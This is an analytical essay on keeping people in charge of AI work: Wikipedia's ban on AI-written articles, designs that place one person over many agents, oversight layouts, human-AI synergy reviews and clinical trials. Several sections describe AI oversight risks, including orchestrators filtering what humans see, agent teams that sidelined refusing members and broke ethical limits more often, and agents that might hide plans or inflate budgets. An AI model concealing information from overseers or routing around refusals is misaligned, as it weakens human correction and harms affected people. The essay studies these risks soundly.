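Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia and make most of its rules. On March 20, 2026, the editors of the English-language edition banned the use of large language models to generate or rewrite articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The previous rule had covered only new articles that AI wrote from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content, and they may use one to translate articles from other editions. The German-language edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, as heise online's *Wikipedia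 bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports.

The editors' main reason was that AI text often broke Wikipedia's rules, which require neutral writing, reliable sources and no original research. The policy, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), warns that even a model asked only to polish a passage can change its meaning so that the sources no longer support it. The other reason was the workload. In 2025 the editors had already allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated articles quickly. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the concern that people could generate bogus content faster than volunteers could delete it. By early 2026, reports of problems with AI text were overwhelming the editors.

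Both reasons concern the quality of the encyclopedia, and they would be much weaker if models followed the sources reliably. The editors would then have to decide whether they wanted people to write Wikipedia anyway. But the vote supports Jedlička's point that people can notice what AI is doing to an institution and organise against it. It also fits Shovelain and Mckernon's description of workers who object and managers who respond. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, had stopped a test of AI-written summaries after editors complained. Few companies give the people who do the work this much power over the rules.

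It is harder to tell how well the ban works. The policy warns editors not to punish one another for a writing style that resembles AI, so they need other evidence, such as sources that do not support the text. In September 2026, six months after the ban, Wikipedia introduced a filter for citations that may come from AI and a warning that appears when someone pastes in text with traces of a chatbot, so editors evidently still needed help keeping AI text out.

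The ban also can't stop readers from going elsewhere. In October 2025 Elon Musk's AI company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that combines AI-generated articles with others adapted or copied from Wikipedia. Its readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles. Wikipedia's visitor numbers fell 8 percent in 2025, before the ban, and the Wikimedia Foundation blamed generative AI and social media. Wikipedia does not have to make a profit, so it can probably survive a loss of readers for longer than a company could. But its editors and donors come from its readership, so a long decline would leave fewer people to write articles and enforce the ban.

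## Designs that put one person at the centre of many AI agents

Wikipedia's editors kept people in charge of the encyclopedia by banning most AI writing. Other designs keep a single person in charge while AI systems do nearly all of the work. That person sets the goals and makes the most important choices. The designs differ in how much information reaches the person and in what the AI systems can do without them.

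### Open agency

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes organising AI like a company, with different systems in different jobs. A person gives a goal to several models, which propose rival plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help the person choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a bounded task, a schedule and a budget. Further systems monitor the results so people can revise the plan as work proceeds. Drexler objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that plans and acts to achieve its own goals. Such an agent might keep its plans secret, and people might get only one chance to set its goals.

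Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory for £200 million. Its managers state the goal, the budget and the deadline, and choose among the plans that AI systems propose. One agent then orders the cooling equipment with at most £2 million to spend, another books the builders, and others handle the remaining tasks. If the purchasing agent goes wrong, it can waste £2 million, but it has no authority over the rest of the budget. This is why Drexler thinks the design could work with AI systems that usually, but not always, do roughly what people intend. He accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car.

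Plans are visible in this design because one system has to pass them to another. But if the system that carries out a plan is also an AI, only AI needs to be able to read the plan. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that people may be able to read the plans too, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

### A swarm around one researcher

*Towards a Science Exocortex* (Yager, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for a single scientist. Yager, who works at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, proposes building an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, from a swarm of six kinds of AI agent. Two kinds deal with experiments, and the others explore data, combine it into models, search the literature and generate ideas. The agents mostly talk to one another and pass only the most important decisions and results to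 the scientist. For example, an idea-generating agent might ask an experimental assistant to plan a test, and the assistant might then ask a literature agent for a missing value.

Yager compares the agents to the parts of the mind that produce hunches, and the scientist to the deliberate thinking that accepts or rejects them. The scientist remains the "locus of volition". Agents send messages in plain text, so the scientist can read any message and edit it before another agent acts on it. Urgent matters trigger an alert, but Yager prefers to keep most information at the edge of the scientist's attention. At first, the scientist would review every plan before the agents carried it out. As the tools became more reliable, more of the work would run unattended.

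The main technical worry is that errors accumulate. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, a chain of 50 steps has about a 36 percent chance of being free of mistakes. The harm depends on the step. A bad idea does little harm because the scientist can easily discard it, but a subtle mistake in data analysis can invalidate everything that follows.

Yager left open how to organise the agents, and some later systems use a hierarchy. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a director agent passes findings among the agents that search the web and survey the literature, and a scientist can supply the hypotheses. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes SCION, another hierarchy of agents, in which human scientists pose the main questions, set limits on risks such as toxicity, and step in when the research may need to change direction. In both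 systems, the person is closer to the top of a hierarchy than to the centre of a swarm.

### The scientist as principal

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond one laboratory in a Google DeepMind proposal, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They imagine AI agents that buy data, book laboratory time and hire one another across institutions. The human scientist may then become "the principal, underwriting the actions of AI delegates".

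Suppose a scientist's agent needs evidence from a hospital's patient records. It sends the hospital a specific request, with proof of its permissions and budget. The hospital's own agents run the analysis inside a secure system and shut down when they finish. Only a result that has passed a privacy review leaves the hospital. A person may have to approve the request, but software could settle minor cases. As another check, if an agent's discovery earns royalties, an automatic contract would hold back some of the money until an independent laboratory reproduces the finding.

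The scientist may therefore be several steps away from the work, and the original intention can get lost. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent may carry out any instruction that does not clearly break a rule, so that small misunderstandings pass down the chain. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a drug is safe for elderly patients. The first agent asks a second for safety data, and the second requests the largest dataset available, which covers mostly young adults. Both requests are reasonable, but the answer is no longer about elderly patients. They recommend designing agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it, even if it breaks no rule.

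The proposal also requires scientists to have access to enough computing power and universities to keep training experts even as agents take over the work. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI may produce more than any scientist can review, even in their own field.

### Three experiments with X-rays

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, published in November 2026 by Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, including Yager, is the most detailed record so far of one scientist working with a team of agents. It describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The aim was to map how tiny particles pack together in thin films.

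The scientist gave objectives to an agent called the Team Lead, which turned them into tasks for the others. An Operator ran the instrument, an Analyst processed the X-ray patterns, and a third agent used a statistical model to choose where on the film to measure next. A Writer plotted the results as they came in. The agents did their calculations with established scientific software. The scientist could speak directly to any agent and cut the agents' link to the instrument at any time.

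The system kept every message, and an AI auditor later used them to reconstruct who had contributed what. It first labelled each message without knowing the sender. Two separate passes then extracted the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. If only one pass found a contribution, at least two of three AI verifiers had to confirm it. The auditor also traced each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, and identified who had made, caught and fixed each corrected error. The ranges below cover the three sessions, and the other agents account for the rest.

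| Share of | Scientist | Team Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Text written (measured in tokens) | under 1% | 74–86% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| All decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Decisions on somebody else's idea | 51–55% | 35–44% |

The scientist wrote almost none of the text but made about a third of all decisions and just over half of the decisions about another participant's idea. Between 44 and 52 percent of all decisions drew on an idea or evidence from another participant.

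Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved at least two participants. This is weaker evidence for the scientist's importance than it may seem, because 40 to 55 percent of corrections involved more than one AI agent. The scientist caught other participants' errors in 18 percent of corrections in the first and third sessions and 8 percent in the second. The agents had overlooked some of these errors. In one case, the Team Lead had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw in the Writer's plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then fixed the code. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

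Because the auditor was an AI model, Luthra and colleagues had people and two models from another company check samples of its work. These models confirmed 79 to 94 percent of the chains of events they checked, and a human checker confirmed 62 to 86 percent. The share of decisions that drew on another participant fell to between 37 and 46 percent when only the chains confirmed by both models were counted, but the result for corrections hardly changed.

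Luthra and colleagues studied one scientist at one instrument and did not run the same agents without the scientist. The shares therefore show how the team divided the work, but not how much worse the maps would have been without a person. The benefit over the older method is clearer. A basic automated experiment used to take about six hours to set up and typically needed three experts, whereas one scientist with the agents took around two hours.

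### Twenty agents and two layouts

The number of messages the person has to handle depends on which agents may talk to each other directly. If 20 agents may communicate only through the person, the person has to relay messages for 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair exchanges one message a day and the person spends two minutes on each message, the work would take 6 hours and 20 minutes a day. With 40 agents there are 780 pairs, and the same work would take 26 hours a day.

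If an orchestrator stands between the person and the agents, the person hears from the agents only through it. Suppose it reports five of the day's 190 messages. The person finishes reading in ten minutes but never sees the other 185, and cannot tell from the report whether the orchestrator chose the right five.

Other designs fall in between. The person could approve the few steps that nobody can undo, such as spending money or using up a rare sample. *Intelligent AI Delegation* supports this approach by recommending stricter limits on irreversible tasks. The person could also read a random tenth of the messages. The table assumes that six messages a day call for an irreversible step and that none of those six is among the five in the report.

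| Layout | Messages the person reads | Time per day | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes through the person | 190 | 6 h 20 min | Only what they misread |
| Orchestrator's report | 5 | 10 min | Anything the report leaves out |
| Report and approval of irreversible steps | 11 | 22 min | Errors in the reasoning behind a step |
| Report and a random tenth of all messages | 24 | 48 min | Most errors that happen only once |

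Random checks work much better against faults that recur. A reviewer who reads a random 10 percent of messages has a 10 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in only one message, but if the fault appears in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Approvals can prevent irreversible damage, but they do little to ensure that the agents' conclusions are right.

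The first layout gives the person the most control in principle, but less in practice because tired people misread things. It also makes the agents wait, and the person's workload grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The orchestrator removes most of that work by deciding what the person needs to know, but this also gives it a large part of the person's control.

The X-ray team combined the two layouts. The Team Lead coordinated the work, but the scientist could question the other agents and see the measurements directly. A scientist who had relied only on the Team Lead's report would probably have missed the error in the measurement grid. Luthra and colleagues kept a central lead to give the scientist a single place to steer from, although they note that teams without an orchestrator can grow more easily on some problems. Their agents also shared one instrument, which limited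 how much could happen at once, but this limit doesn't apply to a project that runs entirely on computers.

### What the designs claim to preserve

Drexler and Yager both promise that people can see what the agents intend to do. This is useful only while there is little enough to read. FARS, an autonomous research system, produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built a dashboard that lets one person oversee the first 103 of them. It maps the papers' topics, recurring weaknesses and scores so that the person can choose which to read. An automated reviewer identified the weaknesses and assigned the scores, so the person may overlook a flaw that it missed. It also gave about three quarters of the papers a score between 5 and 6, so the scores are little help in choosing among them. Pal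 and Mueller say that the dashboard does not check whether a paper's claims are true.

A person can keep the power to refuse even when they cannot read everything the agents produce. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a particle physics project in which an agent did much of the analysis, but a human researcher had to authorise production runs and any change to the project's frozen definitions. One purpose was to stop anyone from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results, which can make a chance pattern look like a discovery. A rule like this takes little of the person's time and applies when a wrong decision would do the most damage. The researcher still has to understand a proposed change well enough to know when to refuse it.

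Drexler's design also ensures that no single agent handles the whole task. An agent that only orders cooling equipment has little chance to pursue a secret plan for the factory. The X-ray team divided its work in a similar way, though mainly because running an instrument and analysing data require different knowledge. Its Team Lead took part in nearly everything and made more than half of the decisions, so dividing the work protected less against a faulty lead than against a faulty specialist.

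### How the person can drop out

Drexler notes that the open agency describes roles and the relations between them, "not the systems that fill those roles", and that a highly capable model could fill any or all of them. This makes the design flexible, but a company could also let another model choose among plans and still have an open agency. In the comments on Drexler's essay, one reader worried that the human steps would make the design slow. Another replied that an AI model could judge whether a plan met people's preferences. The first reader, who had assumed that people would answer each question, then withdrew the objection.

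The other designs leave the same possibility open. Yager expects researchers to leave more of the work unattended as their trust grows. Tomašev and colleagues make a human scientist the principal in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they say that principals can be humans or AIs. If the agents count as members of the network, a person who deals only with an orchestrator is what Shovelain and Mckernon call a leaf, and they would automate leaves first.

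A design can therefore give a person a role without giving anyone a reason to keep them in it. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a law that requires a human signature, or goals that take shape only as the person responds to proposals.

### When well-behaved agents drift

Another objection is that a group of agents can behave badly even if each of them behaves well alone. One of Drexler's commenters expected budgets to cause this. If agents with more money achieve more, and people keep the agents that achieve most, the system may come to favour agents that ask for too much. Another commenter replied that the records would expose deceptive agents and people would stop using them.

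Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a business on problems that had led real companies to break the law. In the other two, a software team had to build a product under conflicting demands, such as cutting the cost of hospital care without missing cases of sepsis. On average, the teams served the business goals better but followed the model developer's published rules of behaviour less closely.

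The single agents scored higher partly because they refused more often. When an agent in a consultancy refused, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. But refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents led by 2.92 points on an ethics scale from 1 to 7, and by 2.27 points after the researchers removed every refusal. Agents that worked on a small part of a problem also tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole problem. This complicates the case for Drexler's design, in which dividing the task is supposed to make it safer by preventing any one agent from carrying out a harmful plan. The division can also keep all the agents from noticing that the plan is harmful.

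The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which reviews several studies of this kind, notes that none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. The teams also had no person at the centre. Such a person might have noticed that a proposal was illegal, but if they saw only the final proposal, they would not learn that an agent had refused to work on it. A simple improvement would be to send every refusal directly to the person, without letting the orchestrator decide whether to report it. Adding more AI reviewers may not be enough, since simple forms of review did not close the gap in the experiment.

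### Whether the design is too slow

Some of Drexler's commenters doubted that an open agency could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI, or cheaply enough to win customers. One estimated that having many models check each other would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, but thought companies would pay for it wherever a serious mistake could bankrupt them. Waiting for a person adds more delay, and as with other kinds of human oversight, a rival that skips it may gain an advantage.

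The X-ray experiments suggest that the delay can be modest when people and agents work in parallel. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the experiments, such as a new objective or search area. Half reached the instrument within about 22 minutes of the request, including the time the scientist took to authorise them. While one agent worked on a task, the scientist and the Team Lead could plan the next.

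Agents with almost no supervision can produce far more. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced a large body of notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all. Until someone does, a slower team that checks its results as it goes may have more findings that other scientists can safely use.

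## Does adding a person improve on a stronger AI?

Luthra and colleagues never ran their X-ray agents without the scientist, but other researchers have tested a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together on the same task. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the case for keeping the person has to rest on participation or control.

### Two reviews of the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that made all three measurements. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, had to put very different results on one scale, from predictions of house prices to the classification of images. They converted each result into Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two average scores with how much scores normally vary:

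g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the gap. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = 0.5 means that the first group scored about 5 points more on average, and g = −0.5 means about 5 points less. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

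People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. But the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23), which is the opposite of synergy. In the test with a standard deviation of 10, a typical pair would score 6.4 points more than the person alone and 2.3 points less than the better partner. The pairs did better than both partners where people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

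Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of these experiments used fairly simple systems that predate today's language models. They conclude that the averages describe those experiments and may not apply to current AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

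| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older systems | Generative AI |
| Augmentation | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Synergy | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
| 95% confidence interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Each effect size represents one comparison, and an experiment can include several. The two reviews share almost no studies but show the same pattern, which resolves much of the doubt about older systems. Their confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the figures don't show that the loss has grown.

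The 1,955 effect sizes come from 420 papers, but only 54 of the 451 experiments in those papers tested the AI alone, which is necessary for measuring synergy. Those 54 may differ from the rest in other ways. Their synergy results varied widely, and chance accounts for only about 6 percent of that variation. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or office. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the review mostly covers models that newer ones have since overtaken.

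AI agents did most of the reviewing. They screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. Another agent, built on a different company's model, then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They regard these checks as small and warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

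### Why a second opinion can lower the score

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person wrongly overrides a share f of its right answers and repairs a share r of its wrong ones, the pair is right in a share

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

of cases. As an illustration, take an AI that is right 90 percent of the time and a person who overrides 5 percent of its right answers and repairs 30 percent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases the AI alone gets 900 right. The person spoils 45 of these and repairs 30 of the other 100, so the pair scores 0.885, below the AI's 0.9.

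The person improves on the AI only if (1 − a)r is greater than af, which is the same as

r/f > a/(1 − a).

This is the same break-even point as in the case for the transitional view, rewritten in terms of the AI's accuracy, a. It applies to a doctor, to someone who checks an AI's reading of scans in a drug trial, and to a researcher who corrects agents during a project. With a = 0.9, the person has to be more than 9 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but in the example the ratio is only 6. With a = 0.99, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a person who repairs 30 percent of the errors must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 330 to improve on the AI. Someone who spoils 5 percent of right answers can't improve on any AI that is right more than about 95 percent of the time, even by repairing every error.

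An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows how much the person's own skill matters. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in each of two tasks, so to improve on it, people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. To reach 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers.

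Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the ratio of AI errors people fix to correct answers they spoil will tend to be lowest where AI has overtaken them, even though that is where it must be highest for a person to improve on the AI.

The formula doesn't predict what happens as AI improves, because f and r can change too. People may override a better system less often, which lowers f. But they may also check it less carefully, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot, both of which lower r.

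Some errors also matter more than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues note of radiology and bail decisions. Suppose each repaired error is worth w spoiled answers. A person who spoils 5 percent of the AI's correct answers (f = 0.05) and repairs 30 percent of its errors (r = 0.3) then breaks even at w = 1.5 if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and at w = 16.5 if it is right 99 percent of the time. Average accuracy doesn't show whether people catch the more serious errors.

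### Ways to get more from the pair

A person who is weaker than the AI overall can still improve the result by deciding only some of the cases. Suppose the AI in the example is right in 95 percent of 800 routine cases and 70 percent of 200 unusual ones, which again makes 900 out of 1,000. If a person who is right in 80 percent of the unusual cases decides only those, the total rises to 920. The same person might lower the total by reviewing every case.

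The 2026 review gives some support to this idea. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference in synergy at least this large about 3 percent of the time. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a few such results are likely by chance. The experiments with divided work may also have differed in their tasks or participants, so these results don't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

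Dividing the work is also harder in practice than in the example, because the cases that are hard for AI may be hard for people too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose treatment advice was good overall but weak in complex cases. In an experiment with 228 physicians, those without the advice chose the best treatment for such cases only 47 percent of the time.

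Another possibility is that people need practice with an AI system before they can use it well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies from the 2024 review. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only 10 studies told participants which answers were right. When people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the human–AI pairs tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30). When they received explanations without feedback, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

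This is a reasonable objection to the pessimistic reading, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies varied only the feedback. In three studies with detailed enough data, people learned to align with a better-performing AI, provided they had useful signals to learn from. That brings a pair closer to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn to recognise its mistakes. Feedback may also be slow or missing outside the laboratory. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right.

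Berger and colleagues also point out that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgements independently and combine them with a statistical rule. A person may therefore know something useful that the AI does not, and still be the wrong one to make the final decision.

### Doctors with and without AI

The editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, May 2026) says that AI systems alone can outperform people at complex medical reasoning, even when those people have access to the same systems. This contradicts what the editorial calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone.

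An early example is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, as reported in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. One possible explanation is that the doctors didn't know how to question the model.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more structured way of working would help. They built a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's opinion first, while the others gave their own first. Both groups scored better than doctors who used ordinary reference material. The trial could not establish a difference between their scores and the AI's,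 though it measured the AI on only 30 responses.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap with GPT-5. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed written cases, and an answer counted as right if its first three diagnoses included the correct one.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
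|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone. In every row, the doctors with AI scored below the AI alone.

In the kidney trial, doctors first answered by themselves and then saw GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor reached the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Wrong suggestions did little harm by comparison. Of 69 correct first answers, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

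GPT-5 was right in the 178 responses and in at most 69 others, the ones that doctors had answered correctly from the start. The doctors failed to use its right answer in at least 93 of these responses, so f is at least 93/247, or about 38 percent. If GPT-5 was right 77 percent of the time and f was 38 percent, the doctors would have scored only about 71 percent even if they had corrected all of its errors.

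Most of these failures were probably not deliberate overrides. A doctor who reads a good suggestion but keeps the original diagnosis scores the same as one who deliberately rejects the suggestion. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists likewise corrected only 35 to 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's advice. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI could make this problem worse. But Sánchez also cites experiments in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced doctors' accuracy, so telling doctors to trust AI more in general would be risky too.

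Treatment plans offer another way to combine doctors and AI, because a plan is a list that can include good ideas from both. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 general physicians to write plans, with and without AI, for real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems alone. The doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations, but they also had good ideas that it had missed. Adding the AI's valuable suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced better results than either achieved.

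This is some of the best evidence here that doctors still know things that a stronger AI leaves out, but the doctors did not achieve the potential gain it describes. The calculation added recommendations that were valuable by a specialist panel's standards, and a doctor in a clinic has no panel to sort the good suggestions from the bad. The AI systems also made errors that could have caused severe harm in 3 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the system, usually by leaving out something important. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37 percent of cases.

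### What written cases leave out

Before a medical case is written up, someone has to talk to the patient, examine them, order tests and decide what to include. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their cases presented selected information around a single diagnosis, without the gaps and irrelevant details of real records. Doctors in trials that use written cases also don't have to persuade a frightened patient to accept treatment or check later whether it is working.

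AI's advantage seems to shrink as tests become more realistic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models did better than people in only a third of direct comparisons. The proportion was lower when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those studies presumably tested older models, so the proportion may be higher now.

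The BMJ editorial calls for studies in live care, and a large one appeared in June. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there, worked with or without help from GPT-4o. The AI read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could ignore.

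Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The AI did improve the officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans, as judged by a panel of doctors.

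The officers left a lot of good advice unused, much as the doctors did in the written tests. Of 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, about 92 percent contained mostly or entirely sound advice. The officers followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases and partly in 57.3 percent, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6 percent. Yet few patients in either group came to harm. Perhaps much of the unused advice would have made little difference within two weeks, since many common illnesses get better anyway.

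Agweyu and colleagues did not test the AI without the officers, and it is not obvious how they could have, because GPT-4o had only the information the officers entered. The result therefore depended on the officers, even if they were not the best people to interpret what they found. Tests that use written cases hide this need for a person to gather the information, which will remain at least until machines can examine patients.

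Screening is easier to hand over to AI because a standard image contains most of what the reader needs. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, so it replaced some of their work and assisted with the rest. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise, but the trial did not measure deaths or include a group in which AI read the scans alone.

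AI has already worked alone on a narrower task. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, a system detected 87 percent of cases of eye damage and correctly cleared 91 percent of patients without it, with no specialist checking its readings. Both results met the targets set in advance for the US drug regulator. A specialist might have caught some of the missed cases, but might also have sent more people for treatment they didn't need.

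## What people still contribute to AI-run research

In most of the experiments on diagnosis, the doctor and the AI answered the same question, so the doctor could help only by being right where the AI was wrong. A research project has many steps, and someone who adds nothing at most of them may still change the outcome at one or two. Researchers can find those steps by letting people contribute at different points in the same project and comparing the results.

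### A few interventions or constant approval

Liu, Qiu and colleagues made this comparison in *AutoResearchClaw* (May 2026). Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from literature search to finished paper. Its agents debate hypotheses, run computer experiments and repair the ones that fail. The researchers ran the system on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, which differed only in where it received expert guidance.

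| Mode | Where guidance came | Papers finished | Average quality (1–10) | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
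| CoPilot | All six of the stages above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly as simple approval | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot, in which people gave guidance at six well-chosen stages, did better than Step-by-Step, in which they approved every stage. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without adding information. But the gap looks smaller when measured by acceptable papers, of which CoPilot produced seven from ten topics and Step-by-Step five. People may also have intervened in CoPilot more often than the six stages suggest, because it could pause when the system's confidence was low. The paper's text reports 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step.

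On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60. Late guidance kept the conclusions within what the measurements supported, but it could not supply missing evidence. Either kind alone raised the average by about a point or less, while both together raised it by more than three points.

One topic shows what the guidance changed. The system had to compare cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will do on new data. In the automatic run, all eight methods had an error of zero, so the comparison was uninformative. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. A second check, which rejects invented numbers, accepted the zeros because the experiment had produced them. In CoPilot mode, the guidance included the question of whether the methods gave different results at all. The system then produced a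 usable comparison, and the score rose from 4 to 8.

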